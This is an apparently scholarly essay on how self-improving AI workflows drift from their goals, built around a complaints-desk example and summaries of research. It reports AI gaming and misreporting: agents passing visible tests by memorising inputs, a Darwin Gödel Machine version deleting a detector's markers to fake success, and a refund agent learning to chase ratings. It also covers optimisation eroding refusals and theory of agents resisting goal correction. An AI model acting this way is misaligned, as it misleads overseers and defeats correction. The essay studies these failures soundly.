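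Goal displacement in an office works through people's habits and careers, but it can happen without either in a system that redesigns its own workflow. The outer loop keeps an edit because the score went up, and later versions inherit the edit whether or not the reason behind the score still applies. Offices are also partly protected because, as Kerr points out, some employees care about doing their job well even when nobody rewards them for it. Training language models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests provides similar protection, but a search for higher scores can weaken these tendencies if the score doesn't depend on them.

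Repeated rewriting can also make a workflow worse at tasks it already handled. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), researchers took a workflow that handled simple tasks and let a system called EvoAgentX rewrite it for complex ones. The workflow became much longer. Each repair helped with some difficult case, but the repairs gradually overwrote the concise instructions that routine tasks depended on, even though nobody had decided that those tasks mattered less.

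To check whether such a system still pursues what people asked for, an evaluator can first write down the original request, then compare the score with an independent measure of the same thing, test qualities the score ignores, and trace any divergence through the record of edits.

### Write down the request

"Settle our customers' complaints fairly and quickly" is an official goal. Everyone at the shop can agree with it, but it doesn't tell them what to do when a fair answer takes longer than a quick one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind. The prompt leaves out requirements that seemed too obvious to state and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still do something the user had already ruled out.

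The written statement should therefore contain decisions as well as aims. The manager could write that fairness comes before speed, that a broken heater gets an answer the same day, and that a customer's silence doesn't count as agreement. That last rule would have ruled out the designing program's closing sentence. If she also writes that customers with the same fault get the same refund, she decides a part of the goal that the program would otherwise decide for her. She should date the statement and keep it where the program can't edit it. She should also write it before she sees the winning version, because otherwise she may persuade herself that it does what she wanted.

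A manager won't think of every requirement on the first day. *VeriEvolve* (2026) studies agents that change files and databases on request. The instructions they receive imply many constraints that nobody has turned into tests. The researchers had agents build a first evaluator, used it to improve a workflow, and then looked in the results for constraints the evaluator had missed. A manager can extend her statement in the same way, but she should record why she added each line. She may always have assumed that customers must be able to reach a person, but she may have picked up the idea that refunds over 30 euros need a photograph from the program's own edits, in which case that requirement is only partly hers.

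### Compare the score with a second measure

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built pairs of measures for 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to the kernel of an operating system. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which tests features one at a time. The second set stays hidden and tests the same features in combination, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. The divergence is the difference between the two pass rates:

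Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

The coding agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, whichever of three search methods directed it. Among tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling anything. Running the search longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

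Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. A mediocre programmer who is trying only to meet the specification can get every feature working and then fail to connect them. The study's results fit this reading, because weaker models had larger gaps. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that more capable agents exploit a flawed measure more effectively. Both can be right, because a gap mixes inability with exploitation, and greater skill reduces inability but makes exploitation easier. A gap is therefore good evidence that the score doesn't reflect how well the system did what was asked, but it doesn't explain why.

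The Darwin Gödel Machine did fairly well when its agents were tested on a benchmark other than the one they had evolved on. Jenny Zhang and colleagues found that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. Edits that only suited the quirks of one benchmark should not have helped on the other.

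At the complaints desk, the manager could call some of the customers who stopped replying. Suppose she reaches 50 who dealt with the original workflow and 50 who received the closing sentence. In the first group, 45 consider the matter settled, compared with 35 in the second.

| Version of the desk | Customers who went silent | Silent customers who were satisfied | Silent and satisfied, as a share of all customers |
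|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's original | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| With the closing sentence | 86% | 70% | 60% |

The score rose by 16 points, while the share of customers who were quiet because they were satisfied barely changed. Samples of 50 are too small to prove that the desk got worse, but a real improvement of 16 points is very unlikely if the customers who answered the phone resemble those who didn't.

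She has to keep these results away from the outer loop. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* cites a proof that an agent can in principle exploit any non-trivial stand-in for the true objective. A program that optimised the telephone results would eventually find a way to make customers say yes on the telephone. Loops that grade themselves have this problem from the start, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* warns that they can count activity as progress.

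She also needs a comparison, because complaints change over time. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) freezes a copy of each version and tests it on held-out tasks, alongside a baseline that does the same work but never updates itself. If silence also rises in an unedited copy of the desk, the cause may be a mild winter with fewer broken heaters.

### Probe what the score ignores

A second test of the property being optimized won't reveal damage to other properties. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow, which searches for the workflow with the highest score, to improve a workflow for HumanEval, a programming test that scores only whether the code works. Before and after the search, they also asked the workflow to write harmful software, using a separate benchmark, RedCode-Gen.

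The search began with a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and ran for 20 rounds. In the winning workflow, the model generates three solutions independently and an Ensemble step chooses among them, and nothing in this design looks suspicious.

| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After the search | 5.6% | 83.1% |
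| After the search, with a safety instruction added | 13.1% | 77.5% |

Shao and colleagues traced the change to the Ensemble step, which could amplify unsafe behaviour by picking the more detailed solution. Preferring detail makes sense in ordinary programming, but in one example the step chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

A rough calculation suggests that the structure alone could account for much of the drop in refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three refuse in 0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent of cases. That is close to the 5.6 per cent that the researchers measured, as we would expect if the Ensemble step refused only when all three attempts did. But the attempts can't be fully independent, because all three would tend to refuse the most obviously harmful requests. This would push the rate above 4.8 per cent,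 so other changes to the workflow may also have contributed to the drop.

The added instruction told the Ensemble step to pay attention to safety. It restored about a quarter of the lost refusals and reversed about a fifth of the increase in successful harmful requests. This suggests that adding a sentence to a workflow may do little to repair it, although the result comes from one model and one optimised workflow. More than half of the harmful requests already succeeded in the original workflow, before the search began.

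Nobody had asked AFlow for a workflow that refuses harmful requests, so whether the loss counts as goal displacement depends on the written statement of the goal. If that statement includes "never write malicious software", the search gave up part of the goal for a better score. Otherwise, the search damaged something that people valued but had not included in the goal.

Qualities that play no part in selecting the rewrites can also improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that rewrites the code of an agent for AI research. In eight days it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The researchers then tested the agents on a type of programming task that had not been used in the selection, and measured how often they gamed a visible score. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent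 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

Nobody had made honest work one of the criteria. But the loop ranked each version by scores hidden from the agent, so the agent gained little by gaming the visible ones, and the selection may have indirectly discouraged gaming. The manager's loop has no hidden score, so she has more reason to expect the kind of change that Shao and colleagues found. She could send the desk test complaints from invented customers who are polite, furious, confused or entitled to nothing, and compare how each version treats them.

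### Trace the divergence through the edits

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that when its context grew long, the model running the system sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, complete with test results, without running the tool. The agent could later read these invented results and take them as proof that its code worked.

In a separate 150-round experiment, Jenny Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of eliminating invented tool use. They tested each version on three programming tasks, using an automatic detector to look for invented tool use. A version could earn up to 1 point for avoiding it and another point for using tools properly throughout.

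Version 96 legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several ways of dealing with the invented results. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it did so by removing evidence that the detector relied on, against explicit instructions. The detector then reported success even though the problem remained. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have discarded version 96, the better of the two.

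The researchers could work out what had happened because the archive stores every version with its edits. A perfect score after two edits was an obvious result to check, and there were only those two edits to read. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent. This did not prevent the failure, but it evidently helped, since they report that this kind of failure was more common when the code was visible.

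A reviewer who reads the edits can still miss a problem. The comments in version 114's code describe the change as a move to a more structured format, and a reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked might well have approved it. The reviewer also needs to look beyond the code. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembers earlier conversations and the ratings that followed, and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. The likely cause was in the logs from the preceding ten rounds. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, the customer had rated it highly, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

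The insurance clerks had learned much the same lesson. But with such an agent at the desk, no prompt would have changed, so a manager who reviewed only edits to the workflow would miss the moment the agent's behavior changed. She also needs a record of what entered the agent's memory and when.

### When a known failure keeps running

Finding the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee that the system stops using the faulty version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied detection and recovery separately. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether to permit actions such as using a tool or acting on a user's consent. The models had to make the programs more efficient or easier to maintain while keeping to the same rules. The researchers recorded each program's effects independently and did not count a program as correct if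 it refused everything.

The complaints desk can illustrate the central failure. Suppose customers can authorise a relative to collect their refund. The original program checks the authorisation every time. A more efficient version checks once and stores the answer until the customer's file changes, which is safe under the current rules. Then the shop starts accepting authorisations from care homes, which can withdraw them without changing the customer's file. The more efficient version keeps paying people whose authorisation has been withdrawn.

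In 72 runs, the researchers introduced a change like this after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed all the earlier tests. The unedited originals remained correct. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited tended to fail in the opposite way, by blocking permitted work.

In a further 48 runs, the researchers used selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of these runs, the loop kept choosing the same unsafe program up to the hundredth round, although the archive always contained a correct one. The unsafe program had earned a high score before the rules changed, and the loop still relied on that score. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the loop chose a program that was correct on the refreshed tests in all 48 runs. Five of those 48 programs still made mistakes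 on new combinations of events that the tests had not covered, and three of the five were unsafe.

A loop can also test the right things and still leave a bad program running. In 14 cases, the tests rejected the current program and both proposed replacements. In every case, a rule of keeping the current program unless a better one turned up left the unsafe program in use, and going back to the original program restored safety. The original had also passed under the current rules, and the researchers stress that an old version needs a new test before anyone relies on it. If no version passes, the system should pause.

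The researchers gave editors six rounds to repair 42 programs that had become unsafe. Fourteen programs were still unsafe at the end when the editors worked on the failed code, compared with one when they worked on the original code. The difference was largest for the model Qwen3 Coder, while another model repaired its programs from either starting point. A manager with forty inherited edits may find it easier to return to the version she wrote and add the useful changes again than to patch the latest version.

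Self-improvement remained useful with these precautions. Whether the system used full testing from the start or returned to earlier versions that passed the current tests, the final programs were all correct and cost on average over 43 per cent less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed it if the shop used a program only briefly. The experiments were also easier than most real cases because every run of this kind began with a correct program and an exact statement of what was permitted. No one had established that the manager's original desk settled complaints fairly, so she has no equally safe version to go back to.

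### A goal that may be nobody's

In several of these cases, a system came to serve a goal that no person had requested. This would make the goal the system's own only if every goal belongs to someone, and human organisations give reasons to doubt that.

"When in doubt, pay it out!" guided payments at the insurance company, but apparently nobody wanted them to be generous. The managers hoped for accuracy. The clerks had no wish to enrich policyholders, and Kerr describes many of them as indifferent to the small rewards for good work. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (Linder and Foss, 2018) summarises a general explanation offered by the economist Herbert Simon. He broke an organisation's goals down into constraints on people's roles, which are only indirectly connected to their personal motives. Several constraints can then jointly favour an outcome that none of the people involved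 is aiming for.

This happens even more easily in a workflow. When displacement in a political party serves its employees' interests, an investigator can at least ask who gained. That question doesn't help with the Ensemble step, where there was no gain to find from malicious software. The step applied a preference for detail that had been useful elsewhere.

For the closing sentence at the complaints desk, the origin and function accounts of authorship point mainly to the manager. The control and adoption accounts allow the answer "nobody", because she would reverse the edit if she knew about it and nothing in the search could have refused the goal. None of the accounts assigns the goal to the designing program merely because she didn't want it.

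However, an investigator should rule out a human beneficiary before concluding that nobody set the goal. Kerr observes that people who complain about a behaviour are sometimes getting what they wanted. Fewer refunds save the shop money. If the manager learns about the closing sentence and leaves it in place, the goal is partly hers.

Supporters of the view that goals shift can accept most of this and still attribute the goal to the system. Sociologists say a hospital has operative goals even if no trustee voted for them. If its policies steadily serve one end as staff and circumstances change, the hospital is pursuing that end. By the same standard, a workflow has the goal of discouraging replies if it keeps doing so through forty edits and when handling new kinds of complaint. On this view, a collective can author a goal only in the sense that it has a stable operative goal no person chose.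 Many companies would also fail a test that required a moment of choice.

The comparison with hospitals supports this view less than it seems to. Perrow explained operative goals partly by the structure of power in an organisation, and he treated unofficial goals as those "of some group or individual". He looked for the people or groups whose goals these were, and often expected to find them.

Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because something outside the workflow may be causing it. The 22 unsafe permission programs stayed in use for more than ninety rounds, which could be mistaken for commitment. But in one case that the researchers describe in detail, an out-of-date score had kept the unsafe program in place. The loop dropped it once the scores were refreshed, before the editor had written any new code.

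A supporter might answer that the archive and its scores are part of the system, and that people also drop habits when the rewards stop. That is fair, and it means the result depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. But a stable operative goal is still better evidence of what a collective now does than of who set the goal, because setting a goal requires making a choice, and failing to recheck an old score is not much of a choice.

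A workflow that rebuilt its old goal after people had corrected the measure would support the opposing view much more strongly, because the correction would have removed the most obvious outside cause. The Ensemble step doesn't qualify, even though the safety instruction changed its behaviour so little, because the three attempts were still there and Shao and colleagues had not run a new search with safety in the score. None of these experiments found a workflow that restored a goal in this way, but none was designed to look for one.

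## When the system can change its own measure of success

In nearly all of these systems, people prevented the program from changing its measure of success. That is the best reason to think that people still set the goals, but the restriction is a design choice, and researchers have begun to relax it. A system that could rewrite its own measure would still need some standard for preferring the new measure to the old one, and whether the system sets its own goal depends largely on where that standard comes from.

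### Judging a rewrite by the present goal

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with one routine that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. Its code also contains axioms about the hardware, the program itself and the environment, as well as a utility function, which assigns a number to the machine's prospects. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

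u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, which keeps open the option of a better rewrite later. The machine therefore doesn't simply take the first small improvement it finds.

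A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but it must first prove that the change is worthwhile under the function in its axioms at the time. Suppose such a machine ran the complaints desk and its function rewarded fair settlements. It could switch to rewarding silent customers only after proving that the switch would lead to more fair settlements. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, describes the machine's goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". So even a program with no fixed parts would still be working toward the goal the user defined, and under the origin account the user would be the author of that goal.

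But the function may not capture what the user wants. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The designer may have meant those bits to signal a job well done, but the machine's proofs are only about the bits' values.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goal so that its future versions keep pursuing it, a version of the argument that Totschnig rejects. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

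### Three responses to the same offer

The three kinds differ in how they value the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future day with the utility function it will have that day. An ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but accounts for how a modification would change its behaviour.

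Suppose the answering agent at the complaints desk could observe which complaints it had settled fairly. Its daily utility is the share it settles fairly, currently 0.6. One morning, it gets an offer to replace this function with the share of customers who fall silent, which is 0.7 under its present behaviour. If it accepts, it will answer today's complaints as usual, but from tomorrow it will try to get customers to fall silent, and the share of fair settlements will drop to 0.4.

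Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, so the value of a future with daily utilities x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is

V = x₀ + 0.9x₁ + 0.9²x₂ + …

A constant utility of x is therefore worth x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. Refusing the offer forever is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 to all three agents. If the realistic agent accepts, it gets 0.6 on the first day and 0.4 every day after that, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.4) = 4.2 after discounting.

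| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.0 | 7.0 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 6.0 | 6.0 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6.0 | 4.2 | Refuses |

By the original standard, accepting is worth 4.2 whichever agent does it. The ignorant agent's calculation leaves out the change in its own behaviour, so it can lose almost a third of what it values on a coin toss.

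A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and types a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. It then has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, its only remaining goals are to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

They also prove that a realistic agent is safe in one sense. If its first version acts optimally by the original function, so will every later version, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code.

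That safety also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the manager had given a realistic agent her count of silent customers as its goal and later realised her mistake, the agent would resist the correction. The goal would still be hers on the origin account, but she would have lost the power to change it, which the control account requires. The agent wouldn't clearly have gained authorship either, because it could judge a new goal only by the standard of one that someone else gave it. The hedonistic agent changes goals easily, but it would accept any function it expected to produce a higher number, without considering whether the new goal was worth pursuing. Being able to keep or replace a goal is therefore not enough for authorship in Totschnig's strong sense.

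### From ideal agents to language models

These results apply to agents that have an explicit utility function and choose the action that scores highest on it. An agent that runs on a language model usually has no such function. Its prompt, its trained parameters and the measure in the outer loop all influence what it does, and they can favor different actions.

The theory also assumes that an agent knows what each self-modification will do. In the Hyperagents experiments, the paper reviewer that came to accept 94 per cent of papers had been edited to include phrases such as "critical yet fair". In later notes, the meta agent blamed this wording for making the reviewer too lenient. A system like this could accidentally lose a goal while trying to pursue it if it doesn't know what its edits will do.

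Everitt and colleagues also assume in their proof that an agent's changes to itself don't affect the evidence it receives, and they acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover cases where this is false. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine broke this assumption when it deleted the markers that a detector relied on. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

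Even so, the distinction between the agents is useful for judging an outer loop, which has no desires. Suppose every version of the desk could write its own measure, and the loop kept the version that scored highest on its own measure. A version that always gave itself 100 per cent would win in the first round, which is the hedonistic failure.

The loop could instead evaluate each proposed measure by the old one, as a realistic agent would. But it could then never correct the manager's mistake, because dropping the closing sentence would lower the share of silent customers from 86 to 70 per cent. To improve a bad measure, a system needs a standard independent of both the old measure and the new one.

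### Editing the rule for choosing parents

In most of the Hyperagents experiments, a fixed rule chose which versions to modify. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the meta agent soon replaced it with a version of a well-known formula that gives a bonus to versions with few children:

bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

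N is the total number of children, n is the number that this version has, and c is a weight. If N is 20 and c is 1, a version with no children gets a bonus of 1.74 and a version with four gets 0.78. When scores run from 0 to 1, a version with no children would therefore rank ahead of almost any version with four. Some runs also increased c by 40 per cent when scores stopped changing much.

The average test score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rule the system edited, and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment mainly shows that a system can rewrite this part of the outer loop without ruining the search.

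On the function account, this edit is more important than it looks, because it changed what selection favoured. Later versions of the rule gave bonuses for diversity and recency, so an agent could have descendants because it was unusual rather than because it judged papers well. The system had changed how strongly the researchers' scores influenced the search, but not how the scores were measured. They were still part of the formula and still determined which agents counted as the best at the end.

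### Improving without a score

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed the benchmark score from the loop. Their system, ELITE, starts each round by having a language model read the agent's source code and propose seven improvements. The agent carries out each proposal on a separate copy of itself. It then compares the results, picks out the changes that work well together, and rebuilds them as a single new version. Automatic checks test whether the new version runs and follows basic rules for using tools. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

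The researchers ran this for ten rounds and tested the agents on coding benchmarks afterwards. These are the percentages of tasks solved using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on SWE-bench Pro | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| ELITE, but keeping the copy with the best SWE-bench Pro score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
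| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The systems that used SWE-bench Pro scores did better on that benchmark and worse on the other two. This is consistent with some of their edits helping only on that benchmark, although the version that kept the best-scoring copy was run only once. ELITE also cost less, at about $8 a run compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Prompts that people wrote, rather than a score, helped guide the changes. In one prompt, they asked for "the strongest compatible capability improvements" and told the agent to reject redundant, conflicting or speculative changes. In others, they banned edits aimed at a particular benchmark. People also wrote the automatic checks, chose the number of rounds, and decided which files the agent could edit.

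But the prompts don't define "strongest", so the model had to decide what it meant. In one run, a proposed editing tool matched text so loosely that when asked to replace timeout_s, which wasn't in the file, it changed timeout_ms instead. The agent removed the loose matching but let the tool keep ignoring stray spaces at the ends of lines. No score prompted this change. The agent applied a standard that most programmers share and that the model had presumably learned in training.

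Programmers largely agree that a tool shouldn't edit the wrong setting, but shopkeepers agree much less about what makes a refund fair. If the manager used a system like ELITE, she could ask for changes that settle complaints fairly and quickly, without giving it a count of silent customers. Adding the closing sentence would then raise no score, and a model that applied the word "fairly" might reject it. But the model would also have to decide whether fairness requires equal refunds. Removing the measure therefore makes one kind of goal displacement less likely, but it leaves the program to specify more of the goal.

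She would also have less warning if something went wrong. In the most closely studied run, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse at SWE-bench Pro, and nothing in the loop detected it. The automatic checks can't catch this kind of decline because they only test whether the agent works at all. They still mattered a great deal, because ELITE builds every version on the last, and without them a broken version could become the basis for all later ones.

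### When the evaluator changes too

ELITE uses no measure of performance, whereas *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that changes the one it uses. Its evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The objective stays fixed during each stretch of the search, called an epoch, but can change between epochs. The paper reports gains in writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly.

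Within an epoch, this is an ordinary search with a fixed measure. Any change in who sets that measure would have to happen between epochs, when a new evaluator replaces an old one. For coding tasks, people can check the new evaluator against tests with known answers. Research papers have no such answer key, so it is much harder to tell whether a new evaluator is better at recognising good papers or just gives higher scores to a different kind of paper.

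*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems like these on two axes. The first is what improves, which can be a single answer, the model, the software around it, the environment, or the mechanism that produces improvements. The second is where the feedback comes from, which can be people, task results, the judgements of other AI systems, or "evolving feedback". In evolving feedback, the system uses its experience to make lasting changes to how it generates, interprets and evaluates feedback, including how it formulates criteria.

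Separating the axes is helpful because a system can rewrite nearly all of its code and still receive feedback from a test that people chose. But the category of evolving feedback is too broad to show who sets the goal, since it includes both changes to how a system interprets feedback and changes to the criteria for success. For example, a hyperagent that learns to keep better records of its scores has changed how it interprets feedback, but the researchers' measure of success remains the same.

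### Goals in the weights

A language model could, in principle, reason during training about how its answers will shape later versions of itself and choose answers that protect a goal it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could also preserve a bad goal.

Such a model would resemble Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent more closely than anything in the workflow experiments, since it would consider what its successor will do and judge that by a current goal. But its reasoning would not be strong evidence that the goal was its own, because it would be protecting a goal it attributed to people.

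The mechanism would also be different. ELITE and the hyperagents keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) fixed and directly write the next version of the surrounding code. A model in training can influence its successor's weights only by behaving in ways that affect how training adjusts them. The manager can delete a sentence from a prompt and repeat the trial, but weights contain no sentences to delete, and restoring an old workflow wouldn't undo a change to them.

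The model's weights also affect how workflows are rewritten, because a fixed model brings the same tendencies to every rewrite. Without a score, what counts as an improvement depends more on the model's trained judgement. A system like ELITE may therefore give the company that trained the model more influence over the goal, even though that company never took part in the search.

### Taking the measure away

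If the measure is all that holds a goal in place, the behaviour should disappear once people change the measure. Biologists have a similar problem in explaining how single cells became organisms. Black, Bourrat and Rainey proposed in 2020 that the environment could at first do the work of holding a group together, an idea known as ecological scaffolding. ("Scaffold" here means an outside condition and not the software around a model.)

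*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that such an environment can make cells take part "unwittingly" in selection between groups. If food comes in separate patches and cells rarely move between them, each patch holds a group that can die out or send cells to found new groups. Natural selection can then favour groups that are good at founding new ones, even if the cells have no means of their own for acting together.

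But organisms no longer need those patches. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to find out when a group trait would survive a return to the original conditions. In the model, each cell uses up food and then either divides or leaves for another patch. In the first version, every cell has a fixed probability of dividing. When the amount of food changed, evolution moved this probability to a new best value. When the amount changed back, the probability returned to its earlier value, so the trait did not survive.

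In the second version, a cell's choice depended on how many other cells it sensed nearby, and the trait could persist. Doulcier and colleagues identify three requirements for this. Under the original conditions, both the old and new traits must be stable. Under the special conditions, the old trait must be unstable, so that evolution moves away from it. The special conditions must also last long enough for the new trait to become established.

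To run the matching test on the complaints desk, the manager would start with a version that has evolved for many rounds under the count of silent customers. She would replace that count with her telephone survey, rescore every version in the archive, and let the loop continue. She would also run a second desk that had used only the telephone survey from the beginning. If the first desk soon stopped discouraging replies, the old measure had been responsible. If it continued, she would have to check that the loop had actually tried versions without the closing sentence, since an edit can survive just because no alternative has been tested.

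The desk could pass this test for an uninteresting reason. Perhaps the sorting agent stopped recognising follow-up questions during the months when few arrived. Deleting the closing sentence would then bring in many follow-up questions, the desk would handle them badly, and satisfaction would fall. The loop would therefore keep the sentence, although the second desk would never have added it. This meets the biologists' requirements, because both desks are stable under the new measure and only their histories differ. But the first desk looks more like a company stuck with old software than a collective committed to preventing follow-up questions.

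The comparison also fails in a more basic way. When the patches change, cells still live, die and compete, so selection continues. But if the manager deletes her measure without replacing it, an ordinary search like AFlow can't select anything. The prompts will stay the same until someone edits them, but not because they were selected. She therefore has to replace the measure or hand the desk to a system like ELITE, in which case the result would depend on the model's trained judgement as well as the desk's history.

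*Scaffolding individuality* describes an account on which a full Darwinian individual needs both heritable differences in fitness and internal mechanisms that police its members and mark it off from its surroundings. Biological individuals have such mechanisms, but these workflows mostly lack them. The desk's versions inherit edits and differ in their scores, but the manager runs the outer loop that selects which versions continue.

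That boundary becomes less clear when the evaluator is an agent. *Individuality Through Ecology* points out that other organisms can act as a scaffold, and that a group may eventually absorb them. An evaluator that evolves with the agents it scores could similarly start as an outside condition and become part of the collective. The manager could still switch it off, but that would remove part of the system she was trying to test.

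## Testing whether the collective is an agent with its own goal

Whether an evaluator belongs to a collective depends on what makes the collective a single agent. Philosophers have studied this question for companies, courts and states, and their answer applies fairly easily to software.

A group agent is a collective that has goals and representations of its own and acts on them as a unit. Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of such agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they hold that anything is an agent if, and only if, it has:

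- representational states, such as beliefs, about how things are
- motivational states, such as desires or preferences
- a capacity to process both kinds of state and act on them.

These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to AI systems. He even suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people and their procedures as the hardware instead of circuits.

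Cooperation alone doesn't satisfy the conditions. List says that when workers go on strike together, the agents are still the individual workers. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. Nothing about how this group is organised settles what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, so there may be no answer. A corporation has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, which gives it what Pettit calls purposive flexibility. A simple robot that stands bottles upright whatever their size and position also has this flexibility, but a sunflower that follows the sun does not.

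The complaints desk has some of this flexibility. If a postal strike delays half the parcels, the answering agent can see the delays in the order records and change its replies, but the workflow has no procedure for voice messages if customers start sending them. An orchestrator that decided how to divide up each new complaint would make the desk more flexible, and so a better candidate for a group agent.

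Pettit also expects a human group agent to make commitments and honour them, which requires someone or something to speak for it. The desk does this through its replies. If it promises a refund by Friday, and on Thursday an answering agent with no record of the promise refuses to pay, the desk fails this condition even if each agent did its subtask well.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether group agents exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals synchronise their intentions. List argues that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think that they are. By that standard, the desk counts as an agent only if describing it as one explains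 something that describing its parts does not.

### A goal that no member has

List notes that a group's attitude can differ from every member's. A simple voting rule can produce this result. Suppose three agents at the desk have to decide whether it should aim to telephone everyone who bought a certain heater. Under the workflow's rules, they should adopt this aim if the heaters are dangerous, customers would welcome a call and staff have time to make the calls. The agents vote on each condition separately.

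| | Heaters are dangerous | Customers would welcome a call | Staff have time | Own view of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Answering agent | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Checking agent | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the desk adopts the aim. If the agents had voted on the aim directly, they would have rejected it unanimously. The rule for combining their votes has given the desk a goal that none of its members has.

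A human committee might not stick to such a rule. A member who opposed the calls could vote against a condition she knew to be true, and anyone predicting the committee's decision would then have to know what its members wanted. This makes it less useful to treat the committee as one agent. The problem is smaller in a workflow whose agents have no interest in the result beyond their subtasks.

An agent can have a goal that it didn't set. Pettit says that an agent typically pursues its goals because something selected or designed it to pursue them, or to follow procedures that identify its goals. His bottle robot has the goal of standing bottles upright, but its builders chose that goal. Likewise, the desk has the goal of telephoning heater customers whether the manager or the designing program wrote the voting rule.

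List argues that an AI system above a certain level of autonomy is a new agent, distinct from its designers much as an adult is distinct from his or her parents. Even if he is right about the desk, this would show only that the desk has goals. But one of the four accounts of authorship does depend on whether the collective is an agent, because only an agent can adopt or reject a goal.

### Replacing many agents with one

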